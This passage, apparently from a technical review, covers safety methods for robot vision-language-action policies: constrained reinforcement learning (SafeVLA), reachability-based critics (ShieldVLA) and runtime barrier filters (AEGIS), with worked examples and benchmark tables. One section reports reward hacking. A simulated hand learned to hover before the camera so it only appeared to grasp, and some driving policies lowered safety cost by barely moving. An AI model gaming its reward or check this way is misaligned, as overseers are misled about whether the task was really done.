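The simplest way to discourage contact is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right size depends on the task. In the cup example, the straight path through the vase earned about 0.37 and the careful detour about 0.30. If the arm hits the vase at step 50, discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the detour earns more only if the penalty exceeds about 0.11. In a more crowded kitchen, where the detour takes 200 steps and earns only 0.13, the penalty has to exceed 0.38. A penalty of 0.2 would therefore lead the robot to avoid the vase in the first kitchen but not in the second.

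A very large penalty can instead make standing still the best policy. If even the careful path clips the vase in one attempt in ten, this happens when the penalty is above about 5.

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a budget. Engineers decide how much safety cost they will tolerate per attempt, and training looks for the most successful policy within that limit:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b$$

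Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total safety cost and b the budget. The usual way to solve this still subtracts a penalty, but lets its weight λ adjust itself. After each batch of attempts, the computer compares the average cost with the budget and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b)\big)$$

where α is a step size. While the robot overspends, the weight grows and safety counts for more. Once the cost falls below the budget, the weight shrinks and training can go back to improving the task.

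The weight λ affects the policy through advantages. The reward advantage, A_R, measures how much more reward a behaviour earns than the policy usually gets from the same situation, and the cost advantage, A_C, measures the same difference for cost. Training reinforces behaviour with a high combined score, A_R − λA_C. Suppose trajectory A is fast and risky, with a reward advantage of 1.0 and a cost advantage of 1.5, while trajectory B is slower and safer than usual, with a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of −0.5.

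| Penalty weight λ | Score of A (1.0 − 1.5λ) | Score of B (0.5 + 0.5λ) | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | neither |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | B |

If trajectories like A push the average cost over the budget, the weight rises until B is preferred, so nobody has to know in advance that the preference changes at 0.25.

### SafeVLA and Safety-CHORES

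Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a VLA model in *SafeVLA*. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation in simulation, and trained it further by trial and error in Safety-CHORES, a test environment they built. Safety-CHORES draws on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. A simulated mobile robot with an arm and two cameras chooses among 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres or turning 6 degrees. It has 600 steps to find an object in the home, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch an object, which combines both tasks.

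The simulator charges a cost of 1 for each violation of five kinds:

| Hazard | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined space |
| Blind spot | Hitting an object that the robot saw recently but no longer sees |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing items in a dense group of objects |
| Critical point | Upsetting something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge |
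| Dangerous equipment | Touching an item on a list of hazardous objects |

To find precariously placed objects, the simulator gives every object a tiny push and notes which ones move.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with FLaRe, which trains the same SPOC model by reinforcement learning for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty. They set the budget at 20% of the cost FLaRe had settled at. They ran about 170 to 200 attempts per task, in homes the robot had not seen in training. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

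| Method | Finding an object | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% / 13.50 | 86.0% / 10.29 | 14.0% / 13.97 |
| FLaRe, task reward only | 82.2% / 12.36 | 91.2% / 7.08 | 60.5% / 43.36 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.76 | 91.8% / 7.50 | 45.0% / 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.08 |

The fetching column supports the diagnosis behind this approach. Reinforcement learning for success alone made the robot four times as successful as imitation had, but also tripled its cost. SafeVLA kept the success and removed most of the cost. Its total cost over the three tasks is 83.58% below FLaRe's, the headline figure that Zhang and colleagues report. Another of their tables lists SafeVLA's fetching cost as 8.98 instead of 8.08, which would make the total reduction about 82%.

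The fixed penalty lowered success on two tasks and did not reduce the cost of picking things up. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed weights, and none that met the budget matched SafeVLA's success rate. In principle, a fixed penalty equal to the weight the rule settles on would favour much the same policy, but engineers would have to search for that weight. SafeVLA's weight starts at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, so an average cost 10 above the budget would raise it to about 0.35 in one update, enough for trajectory B to score higher than trajectory A. In training, the cost usually fell below the budget within about a million steps, and the success rate continued to rise slowly after that.

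In one set of navigation tests, 97% of the total reduction in violations came from fewer corner collisions, which fell from 7.79 to 0.54 per attempt, and fewer blind-spot collisions, which fell from 3.73 to 1.09. Damage to fragile collections fell from 0.25 to 0.03. Contact with dangerous equipment was rare throughout, but slightly more common with SafeVLA (0.065) than with FLaRe (0.020). Every violation counts as 1 in training, so bumping into a wall for ten steps weighs as much as ten contacts with a hot stove, and training mostly targets the common, mild violations. Zhang and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity, and the method also works when violations are weighted by severity.

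Even a good safety cost teaches a robot little if its training scenes lack hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same method in single-room scenes without the five hazards, the safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and the success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. This result supports part of the case for broader training data.

Tests in unfamiliar conditions gave mixed results. With altered colours, lighting and materials, SafeVLA's safety-violation score when finding objects rose by 59% on average, but stayed far below FLaRe's score in normal conditions. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model suggest five new kinds of violation, such as getting stuck in doorways. On these, SafeVLA's total violation score was 0.53, against 11.14 for FLaRe. The original five rules already covered more than 95% of the new violations, so the test gives little evidence about hazards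 of a different type, although Zhang and colleagues present the result as generalisation to new safety rules.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot for a pick-up task. A separate program first turned the camera images into object positions for the policy. The researchers provide videos of the robot avoiding obstacles but do not report a violation rate.

### Learning from comparisons

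Fan and colleagues point out that SafeVLA's cost function is defined only for Safety-CHORES. Someone had to program each safety rule into a simulator that records every contact and every object's position. In a real kitchen, it is often easier to watch two recordings and say which was safer than to program such rules.

Preference-based training uses such comparisons directly. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, each example consists of a preferred attempt τ⁺ and a rejected attempt τ⁻, and training minimises

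$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

The reference policy π_ref is a copy of the model from before this training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the policy responds. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred attempt more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. If both attempts carried the cup to the tray and only one hit the vase, the policy mainly learns to avoid the vase. Fan and colleagues made π0.5 safer this way, using pairs of safe and unsafe successful attempts.

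But a comparison contains less information than a cost. It does not show whether the rejected attempt scratched a table or burned someone, and it does not limit how often violations may happen. The preferences also have to be about safety. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains policies on safety costs predicted by a world model (a learned simulator), classes the preference-based method GRAPE as a training method that takes safety into account. Zhang and colleagues object that GRAPE mainly improved task performance and imposed no explicit safety constraint.

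### When a collision is already certain

Costs and comparisons register a collision after it has happened. Reinforcement learning can attribute some of the collision to earlier steps by predicting future cost, but an ordinary prediction describes what the current policy will probably do, not whether the robot could still avoid the collision by acting differently.

The reachability value, which SAFE-GIL used to aim its pushes, does. With ℓ(s) for the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, it is the smallest margin over time under the safest possible behaviour:

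$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

A robot that drives straight ahead at 1 metre per second, cannot steer, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 0.20 metres ahead, the robot's margin is +0.20, and a safety cost based on contact is still zero because the robot has touched nothing. But its reachability value is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, because no action can prevent the collision. At 0.30 metres, the value would be +0.05, and braking immediately would still prevent the collision. A useful warning has to come before the value turns negative, but a contact cost stays at zero until the robot hits the obstacle.

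Calculating this value exactly requires a model of how the robot moves. A neural network can instead estimate it from experience. This network, called a safety critic, learns a value Q for each pair of state and action from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

where s′ is the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas this equation keeps the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the best value available from the next state. If the margin is 0.20, the best next value is −0.05 and γ is 0.99, then Q is 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × (−0.05), or about −0.048. Bad news from the future outweighs the comfortable present.

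The discount factor makes learning stable, but it also limits how far ahead the critic can detect violations. If the margin stayed at 0.20 until an unavoidable violation of −0.05, the equation would give a positive value whenever that violation was more than 22 steps away.

### How ShieldVLA uses the reachability value

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) built a training method around such a critic. They argue that SafeVLA's penalty weight applies everywhere, so it makes the robot cautious even where there is no danger. ShieldVLA uses the critic to determine what the policy should learn from each situation in the training data.

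The critic looks at the camera image and the action that the policy favours. If the estimated value is above a small threshold, the update improves task reward and ignores safety. If the value is at or below the threshold, the update ignores the task and moves the favoured action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Written as a loss,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_o\big[\,\zeta(o)\,L_{\text{reward}}(\theta;o) - \beta\,(1-\zeta(o))\,Q(o,\bar a_\theta(o))\,\big]$$

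where o is the image, ā the favoured action and ζ the gate, which is 1 in situations that the critic considers safe and 0 elsewhere. The factor β adjusts itself to a cost budget, much like SafeVLA's penalty weight, but affects only the situations that the critic considers unsafe. After training, the robot runs the policy alone, without the critic or the gate.

The critic needs a safety margin for every image, and a camera doesn't measure one. Tayal and Nambi use Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, as a judge. For the wheeled robot, it scores each image from 0 to 1 on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how little room is left to manoeuvre. The five scores have weights of 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3, so scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.3 give a severity of 6.6 out of 19.

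A simple statistical model then converts severity into a margin, which is positive when the attempt was probably safe and negative when it was probably unsafe. The model learns from one yes-or-no label per attempt, which records whether anything unsafe happened, so people do not have to label individual images. The robot does not need the judge after training.

### What ShieldVLA achieved

Tayal and Nambi tested the method on five simulated tasks. In three of them, a car that can only steer avoids round obstacles seen from above, a TurtleBot drives to a coloured ball past a cylinder, and a Franka arm reaches for a target on a table with a cylinder in the way. The other two are the object-finding and fetching tasks from Safety-CHORES. The success rate counts only attempts that reach the goal without any violation, and each figure comes from 200 attempts.

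| Task | Task reward only | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, finding | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka arm | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had more safe successes and lower costs than SafeVLA on every task, with an average lead in safe success of 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi also report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in their results average about 47%, and comparing total costs gives 55%. The smallest gap in cost, 1.44 against 1.82 for finding objects, is uncertain because ShieldVLA's cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 across three training runs and SafeVLA's has no reported measure of spread.

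SafeVLA found the object in 86.5% of attempts in its original tests. Under the stricter definition of success, which also requires no violations, it succeeded in only 59% of attempts here, with almost the same average safety cost. If the two tests are comparable, about a third of its successes were unsafe even after constrained training. ShieldVLA's best result was 68%, so almost one in three attempts still failed or broke a rule.

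On the TurtleBot task, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic and the judge but replaced the gate with a penalty that applied at every step. Safe success fell from 54% to 33%, about the same as SafeVLA's 34%. Cost rose only from 6.90 to 7.80, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA. The critic and its training signal therefore seem to explain most of the reduction in cost, and the gate seems to explain the higher success. This fits the argument that penalising every step makes a robot too cautious, although the evidence comes from a single task.

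In the car task, raising the gate's threshold from 0 to 0.15 lowered the cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and left success almost unchanged, at 42% and 41%. The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, because success at the default threshold was 37% in this test but 32% in the main results.

In another test, the critic received one of two margins, +1 in safe situations or −5 in collisions, instead of the judge's graded scores.

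| Task | Yes/no signal | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot | 31% / 2.80 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, finding | 65% / 1.60 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 60% / 7.14 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka arm | 25% / 1.20 | 45% / 3.50 |

On the TurtleBot and Franka tasks, graded scores raised safe success by about 20 points over a yes/no signal but more than doubled the cost. Tayal and Nambi explain that a yes/no signal doesn't show how close a collision is, so the gate closes too early and the policy gets too little practice at the task. On the fetching task, the yes/no signal gave more safe successes and a higher cost. Graded scores were better on both measures only in finding objects. An engineer who cares most about avoiding contact might reasonably choose the yes/no signal for the Franka arm.

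Tayal and Nambi then tested SafeVLA and ShieldVLA with new colours, new lighting and both together, without retraining. On the TurtleBot task, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to about 22.7 in every condition. ShieldVLA's changed from 6.90 to 7.8 with new colours, 5.7 with new lighting and 10.7 with both. In object finding, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.44 to between 0.77 and 1.17, while SafeVLA's rose to between 2.33 and 3.42. In fetching, ShieldVLA's cost rose from 5.50 to at most 7.18.

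Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more pessimistic when images look unfamiliar, so the gate closes earlier and steers the robot towards recovery. But the gate works only during training. Whatever makes the deployed policy more robust must therefore be in its parameters, and these experiments do not identify it.

### Budgets hold only on average

Hu and colleagues, who favour runtime filters, object that safety is only a soft goal in reinforcement learning and that nothing enforces a limit while the robot runs. A limit of one violation per attempt on average allows 99 attempts with no violations followed by one with 100.

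Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained driving policies in simulation with a standard self-adjusting penalty weight and a budget of 25 per episode. In the densest traffic, 39.2% of episodes exceeded the budget and 31.6% exceeded 100, four times the budget. The average must therefore be above 31, so the policies did not meet the budget even on average. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so unfamiliar roads cannot explain this.

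One reply is to set much stricter cost budgets. If each violation adds 1 to an attempt's cost, the share of attempts with a violation can't exceed the average cost. A policy that actually keeps its average cost below 0.05 therefore breaks a rule in at most 5% of attempts. SafeVLA's budget for finding objects was about 2.3, which is too high to limit the violation rate. When Zhang and colleagues halved that budget, the cost fell further and the success rate fell slightly.

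Constrained training can also make the worst cases less severe, though it doesn't guarantee this. The worst SafeVLA attempt incurred about one thirty-fifth of the safety penalty of the worst FLaRe attempt. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by constraining the average penalty over only the worst attempts. ShieldVLA's critic evaluates individual situations rather than averages, but Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their safety claims are empirical, since the critic learns from limited data and an imperfect judge. None of these replies fully answers Hu and colleagues' objection, because a trained policy may break rules only rarely, but nothing stops it when it does.

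### Robots that exploit the signal

A policy learns whatever raises its score, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of short video clips as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The easiest way for a policy to reduce its safety cost is to do less. Tetteh and Fleming added a bonus for images that CLIP, an older vision-language model, matched to descriptions of safe driving. In the densest traffic, the share of episodes with a safety cost more than four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share with zero cost and very little reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so part of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. In the easiest setting, the share of episodes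 with very high safety costs rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and Tetteh and Fleming could not explain why.

A simulated race provided a clearer case. In 1,000 test episodes, no car completed any of the track's seven stages. Across six groups of policies, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven (correlation 0.98), so a low cost mostly meant that the car had barely moved.

SafeVLA's results are harder to dismiss in this way because its success rate rose while its cost fell. However, one of its most striking results may partly reflect inactivity. On tasks that Zhang and colleagues had made practically impossible, SafeVLA's cost was 2.20 per attempt and FLaRe's was 71.68. They observed that SafeVLA often explored for a while and then largely stopped moving. Stopping is sensible when a task is impossible, but such a test cannot distinguish careful movement from little movement.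 Safe success rates, like those in *ShieldVLA*, avoid this problem because a robot that stands still scores zero.

### Judges that make mistakes

When a vision-language model is the judge, safety depends partly on how well that model judges risk. On the object-finding task, Tayal and Nambi's judge rated a randomly chosen unsafe image as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is low partly because every image from an unsafe attempt counts as unsafe, including those from long before anything went wrong. But on the TurtleBot task, where the simulator provides the true distances, the judge still reached only 60.8% on difficult images from shortly before contact, and that was after a larger model had suggested two additional questions.

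CLIP did worse as an early warning. In the simulated race, Tetteh and Fleming checked whether its scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. The scores rose in none of the 96 comparisons, and on average they were lower before contact than at other times. Counting the steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better. Tetteh and Fleming also used CLIP's danger score to adjust the penalty weight, but they first averaged it over thousands of steps. This removed any information about when the danger occurred, so even a perfectly accurate score could not have given a warning this way.

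ShieldVLA relies less on the judge to predict collisions, because the critic can learn to do so. Once the critic has learned that a collision is bad, its training equation also gives low values to the earlier states from which the collision could no longer be avoided. The judge therefore only has to recognise a collision when it happens. The yes/no experiment supports this: a signal that reacted only to actual collisions reduced the TurtleBot's cost to 2.80. Using a weaker judge also did surprisingly little harm. With a version of Qwen3-VL a quarter of the size, which was close to guessing on the difficult images, ShieldVLA still reached 56% safe success at a cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 with the larger judge.

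Accurate distances are still better where they are available. In the car task, replacing the judge's scores with the true distance to the obstacles raised safe success from 32% to 38% and lowered the cost from 1.30 to 1.13. A bigger uncertainty is whether either kind of signal works outside simulation, where Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested their method. They also warn that the critic learns the boundary of safety only from situations the robot visits, so learning it is difficult when unsafe events are very rare.

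### Reinforcement learning on real robots

The best evidence that better signals change how real robots behave comes from work that was not aimed at safety. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a successor to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 that learned from its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took control to correct the robot. The reward was −1 for every step, plus a large penalty if the attempt failed.

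A second network learned from these data to predict how much longer the robot would need to succeed. The computer then labelled each recorded action positive if it led to a sufficiently better outcome than expected, and negative otherwise, except that it labelled all human corrections positive. The policy trained on all the actions and their labels. In use, the robot receives the label "positive" so that it produces the better kind of action. Bad attempts remain useful as examples of negative actions.

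After the model learned from its own attempts, it failed roughly half as often at making espresso and folding a varied set of laundry, and its successful attempts per hour more than doubled. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The peer-reviewed version by Amin and colleagues (2026) also reports robots folding laundry in real homes for hours at a time.

Fewer failures do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The reward includes no penalty for unsafe behaviour, and neither version reports a violation rate. In the espresso task, dropping the coffee holder or spilling the coffee counted as a failure, so some of the improvement may be in safety. But timeouts also counted as failures, and they caused most of the failures in the box assembly task.

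One experiment shows that a training signal can remove a specific unwanted habit. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers started every attempt from a position that provoked this mistake and marked collar-down folds as failures. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any new demonstrations or corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Engineers could mark broken vases as failures in the same way, but a robot that learns from real attempts would have to break some vases first.

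## The case for runtime constraints

A large neural network has far too many possible inputs for engineers to test them all, however they train it. Supporters of runtime constraints conclude that no trained network should have final control over a robot's movements. They put a safety filter between the policy and the motors to check every action.

The argument for runtime constraints relies on the check being much simpler than the task. A robot needs a network that can interpret images and instructions to carry a cup across a cluttered table, but checking that its gripper will stay clear of a vase takes only two positions and some arithmetic, which engineers can inspect and sometimes prove correct. A runtime filter also works with an existing policy, without retraining. Hu and colleagues object to retraining because it needs a lot of computing power and safe real-world data are expensive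 to collect. A filter can also protect a vase that was put on the table this morning, provided that it receives the vase's position.

### Slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function h(x) is positive when the robot's state x is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The simplest example is the spare distance between the gripper and the vase, beyond whatever gap engineers want to keep. A filter could let the robot move freely until h reaches zero and then forbid any further approach, but this would require the robot to stop instantly. The barrier condition instead limits how fast h may fall, and tightens the limit as h gets smaller:

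$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The rate α is a positive number that engineers choose. To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply h by e^(αt). The derivative of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never decreases. It follows that

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

and a robot that starts with a positive margin always keeps one. With 0.20 metres to spare and a rate of 2 per second, at least 2.7 centimetres remain after one second.

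If the gripper moves straight towards the vase at speed v, the spare distance h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With 0.20 metres to spare, the limit is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 metres per second, so the filter reduces a requested speed of 0.50 metres per second to 0.40. With 0.05 metres to spare, the limit is 0.10 metres per second.

In three dimensions there are many ways to make an unsafe action safe, and the filter picks the one closest to what the policy requested:

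$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot u \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

Here u is the gripper's velocity and ∇h points directly away from the vase, the direction in which the margin grows fastest. If the requested velocity already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it adds just enough velocity away from the vase to meet it. Suppose the policy requests 0.50 metres per second towards the vase and 0.30 sideways when the margin is 0.20 metres. The filter adds 0.10 metres per second away from the vase, which leaves 0.40 towards it and the full 0.30 sideways. The arm can keep moving around the vase while it slows its approach.

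A higher rate lets the robot work closer to obstacles at speed but leaves less room for error. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 0.50 metres per second, that is 1 metre per second squared with a rate of 2 and 5 with a rate of 10. If the brakes are weaker than this, distance alone is not a valid barrier function, and h has to include the stopping distance, as the reachability value does. A higher rate also requires the filter to run more often. With 20 checks per second and a rate of 10, the robot can cover at most half the remaining distance between two checks. With a rate above 20, it could pass the boundary before the next check.

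### Other ways to intervene

A predictive filter simulates the next few moments instead of evaluating a formula at the current one. It accepts an action only if the robot could still reach a safe state afterwards, usually by braking. The robot from the previous section drives at 1 metre per second and needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the filter checks every tenth of a second, the robot travels 0.10 metres between checks, so the filter allows driving on at this speed only with at least 0.35 metres of free space ahead. With 0.40 metres, the robot continues. At the next check 0.30 metres remain, so it brakes and stops 0.05 metres from the obstacle. A barrier filter with a rate of 2 would have started slowing the robot at 0.50 metres. The predictive filter intervenes later, but it depends on predicting the whole stop correctly.

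*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, distinguishes two kinds of safety guarantee. Some methods prove once that a condition keeps every possible trajectory safe. Others check each proposed trajectory by calculating whether any position the robot might reach overlaps with an obstacle. Both guarantees hold only if the estimated positions and the model of the robot's motion are accurate.

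| Method | Response to an unsafe action | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Changes the action as little as possible | A barrier function and a model of how actions affect it | A valid function is hard to find for complicated robots |
| Predictive filter | Keeps to the last plan that passed the check | An accurate model over several steps, and a manoeuvre that ends safely | More computation at every step |
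| Fallback controller | Hands control to a simpler program, for example one that lifts the arm away | A program that is safe from every state in which it may take over | Interrupts the task |
| Plain stopping | Brakes | Reliable brakes and enough distance | Ends the task, and not every robot is safe when stopped |

Plain stopping is the easiest method to verify, and for an arm bolted to a table it is often enough. But a sudden stop can spill the water in the cup, and a stationary arm cannot move out of the way of something coming towards it. In practice, engineers combine these methods. For example, a barrier filter needs a fallback for when no action satisfies all the constraints.

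### How AEGIS protects an obstacle

A policy that works from camera images does not supply the positions that a barrier function needs. Nor can a filter simply treat every object as an obstacle, because the robot has to touch some of them. AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues presented in December 2025, handles both problems in four steps:

1. **Naming the obstacle.** A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image. Its prompt tells it to name the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, including its colour and type, such as "red milk carton".
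2. **Locating it.** A second network, GroundingDINO, draws a box around the named object in the image. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into points in space, and AEGIS merges the points from two viewpoints. It then discards the fifth of the points farthest from the centre, along with anything outside the workspace, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
3. **Fitting ellipsoids.** AEGIS calculates the smallest ellipsoid that contains these points. A second ellipsoid of fixed size, with half-axes of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, represents the gripper.
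4. **Correcting the action.** The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. At every step the filter finds the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the barrier condition, with a rate of 10.

AEGIS measures the distance by placing a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and calculating how far beyond the plane the obstacle's ellipsoid lies. If any such plane leaves a gap, the ellipsoids cannot overlap. AEGIS gradually rotates the plane towards the position with the widest gap, because a badly placed plane would underestimate the distance and keep the arm too far from the obstacle.

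The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the robot's control cycle. Most of the difficulty is in the first two stages, which have to turn an image into a reliable shape.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their version of LIBERO with added obstacles. A collision doesn't end the attempt, so the robot can knock over an obstacle, such as a milk carton, and still succeed. The test for collisions is strict. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that the benchmark's code registers a collision when the obstacle's movements along the three axes add up to more than a millimetre, whether or not the robot touched it.

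Each cell gives the share of attempts without a collision, followed by the success rate.

| Group of tasks | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% / 59.3% | 68.0% / 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% / 60.0% | 76.5% / 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% / 57.5% | 71.3% / 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% / 54.3% | 59.8% / 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% / 57.8% | 68.9% / 67.5% |

AEGIS made collision-free attempts four times as common. When the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9% of attempts, compared with 18.7% for π0.5 alone. OpenVLA-OFT, also without a filter, avoided collisions less often than π0.5. Hu and colleagues list its average collision-free rate as 5.7%, but their four group results average 11.3%. AEGIS also raised average task success, which Hu and colleagues attribute to toppled obstacles often blocking the target, but success fell in the long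 tasks.

The original AEGIS results do not include safe success, but the limits from the first section show that it must be between 36.4% and 67.5% with AEGIS and at most 17.1% without it. AEGIS therefore at least doubled safe success. Agarwal later ran AEGIS on the same benchmark, using a different vision-language model to name the obstacles. Safe success was 49.8%, compared with 15.1% for π0.5 alone, and the collision rate was 30.8%, close to the original 31.1%.

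Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, on two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements. In their videos, π0.5 hits obstacles that AEGIS avoids, but they report no collision counts.

### What the theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet almost a third of attempts on their own benchmark ended with a collision. Both can be true because the proof assumes that AEGIS has picked the right obstacle, that each ellipsoid completely encloses the object it represents, and that the gripper starts at a safe distance. The theorem also covers only the end-effector (the gripper at the end of the arm), so the forearm could knock a vase off the table without violating the guarantee.

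AEGIS's own method can conflict with the second condition. It discards the farthest fifth of the points to remove stray measurements, but if those points were accurate, this can also cut off the spout of a jug or the neck of a bottle. The ellipsoid then encloses the remaining points but not the whole object. Hu and colleagues list this excessive filtering as one cause of the collisions that still occurred, along with wrongly named obstacles, inaccurate positions and unguarded parts of the arm.

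AEGIS also protects only one obstacle at a time. If there are two vases on the table, the vision-language model selects one, and no constraint keeps the arm away from the other.

### Guarding the arm against moving hazards

Agarwal extended AEGIS in two directions. Five ellipsoids now represent the gripper, the wrist and the forearm, with three of them along the forearm, and each adds its own constraint to the correction. The policy commands only the gripper's velocity u, so the filter has to work out how fast each guarded part will move as a result. It estimates this as

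$$v_k = J_k\, J_{ee}^{+}\, u$$

J_ee⁺ converts the gripper command into joint speeds, and J_k converts those joint speeds into the motion of part k. An arm with seven joints can produce the same gripper motion in different ways, so the predicted motion of part k may not be exact. The elbow, the upper arm and the object in the gripper have no ellipsoids. In the cup task, the filter might therefore keep the hand clear of the vase but let the cup hit it.

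When a hazard moves, the filter keeps the shape of the ellipsoid it fitted at the start and moves its centre. It tracks a grid of points on the object between camera images (optical flow) and updates the position every five steps. This takes about 3 milliseconds on a laptop processor, far less time than detecting the object again. The method assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and does not turn much.

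Agarwal tested the filter in six simulated conditions, one with a stationary hazard and five with a hazard moving at 5 centimetres per second. Each condition had 624 attempts per method. OSCBF is another barrier filter, which works on the forces at the robot's joints. The contact column counts only attempts in which the robot itself touched the hazard.

| Method | Collision (%) | Contact (%) | Success (%) | Safe success (%) |
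|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.6 | 53.9 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
| OSCBF | 49.0 | 31.9 | 65.2 | 41.9 |
| AEGIS | 35.7 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 44.9 |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.3 | 13.2 | 61.4 | 50.4 |

The lower collision rate compared with AEGIS is statistically significant, but the higher safe success rate is not. The methods also enclose the robot and the hazard in different shapes, which can substantially affect the collision rate. When OSCBF used a sphere around the hazard instead of the fitted ellipsoid, its collision rate in one condition fell from 31.7% to 25.8%.

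Two more controlled tests separate the effects of the extensions. With a stationary hazard and everything else unchanged, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres, the collision rate was 30.3% with an ellipsoid fixed at the hazard's starting position and 22.4% with Agarwal's full system. These two versions also used different descriptions of the hazard, so tracking may not account for the whole difference.

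The remaining collisions were milder. The typical collision pushed the stationary hazard 14.8 centimetres without a filter and 3.3 centimetres with the filter on all the guarded parts.

Poor perception does not explain all of the remaining collisions. Even when the filter was given the hazard's exact shape and motion, which no real robot would have, the collision rate was 21.9% with only the gripper guarded and 14.4% with the wrist and forearm guarded too. Unguarded parts and imperfect predictions of the arm's motion may have caused some of these collisions. The filter also gives no protection when no action satisfies all five constraints, because it then carries out the policy's original action. A controlled stop would usually be better.

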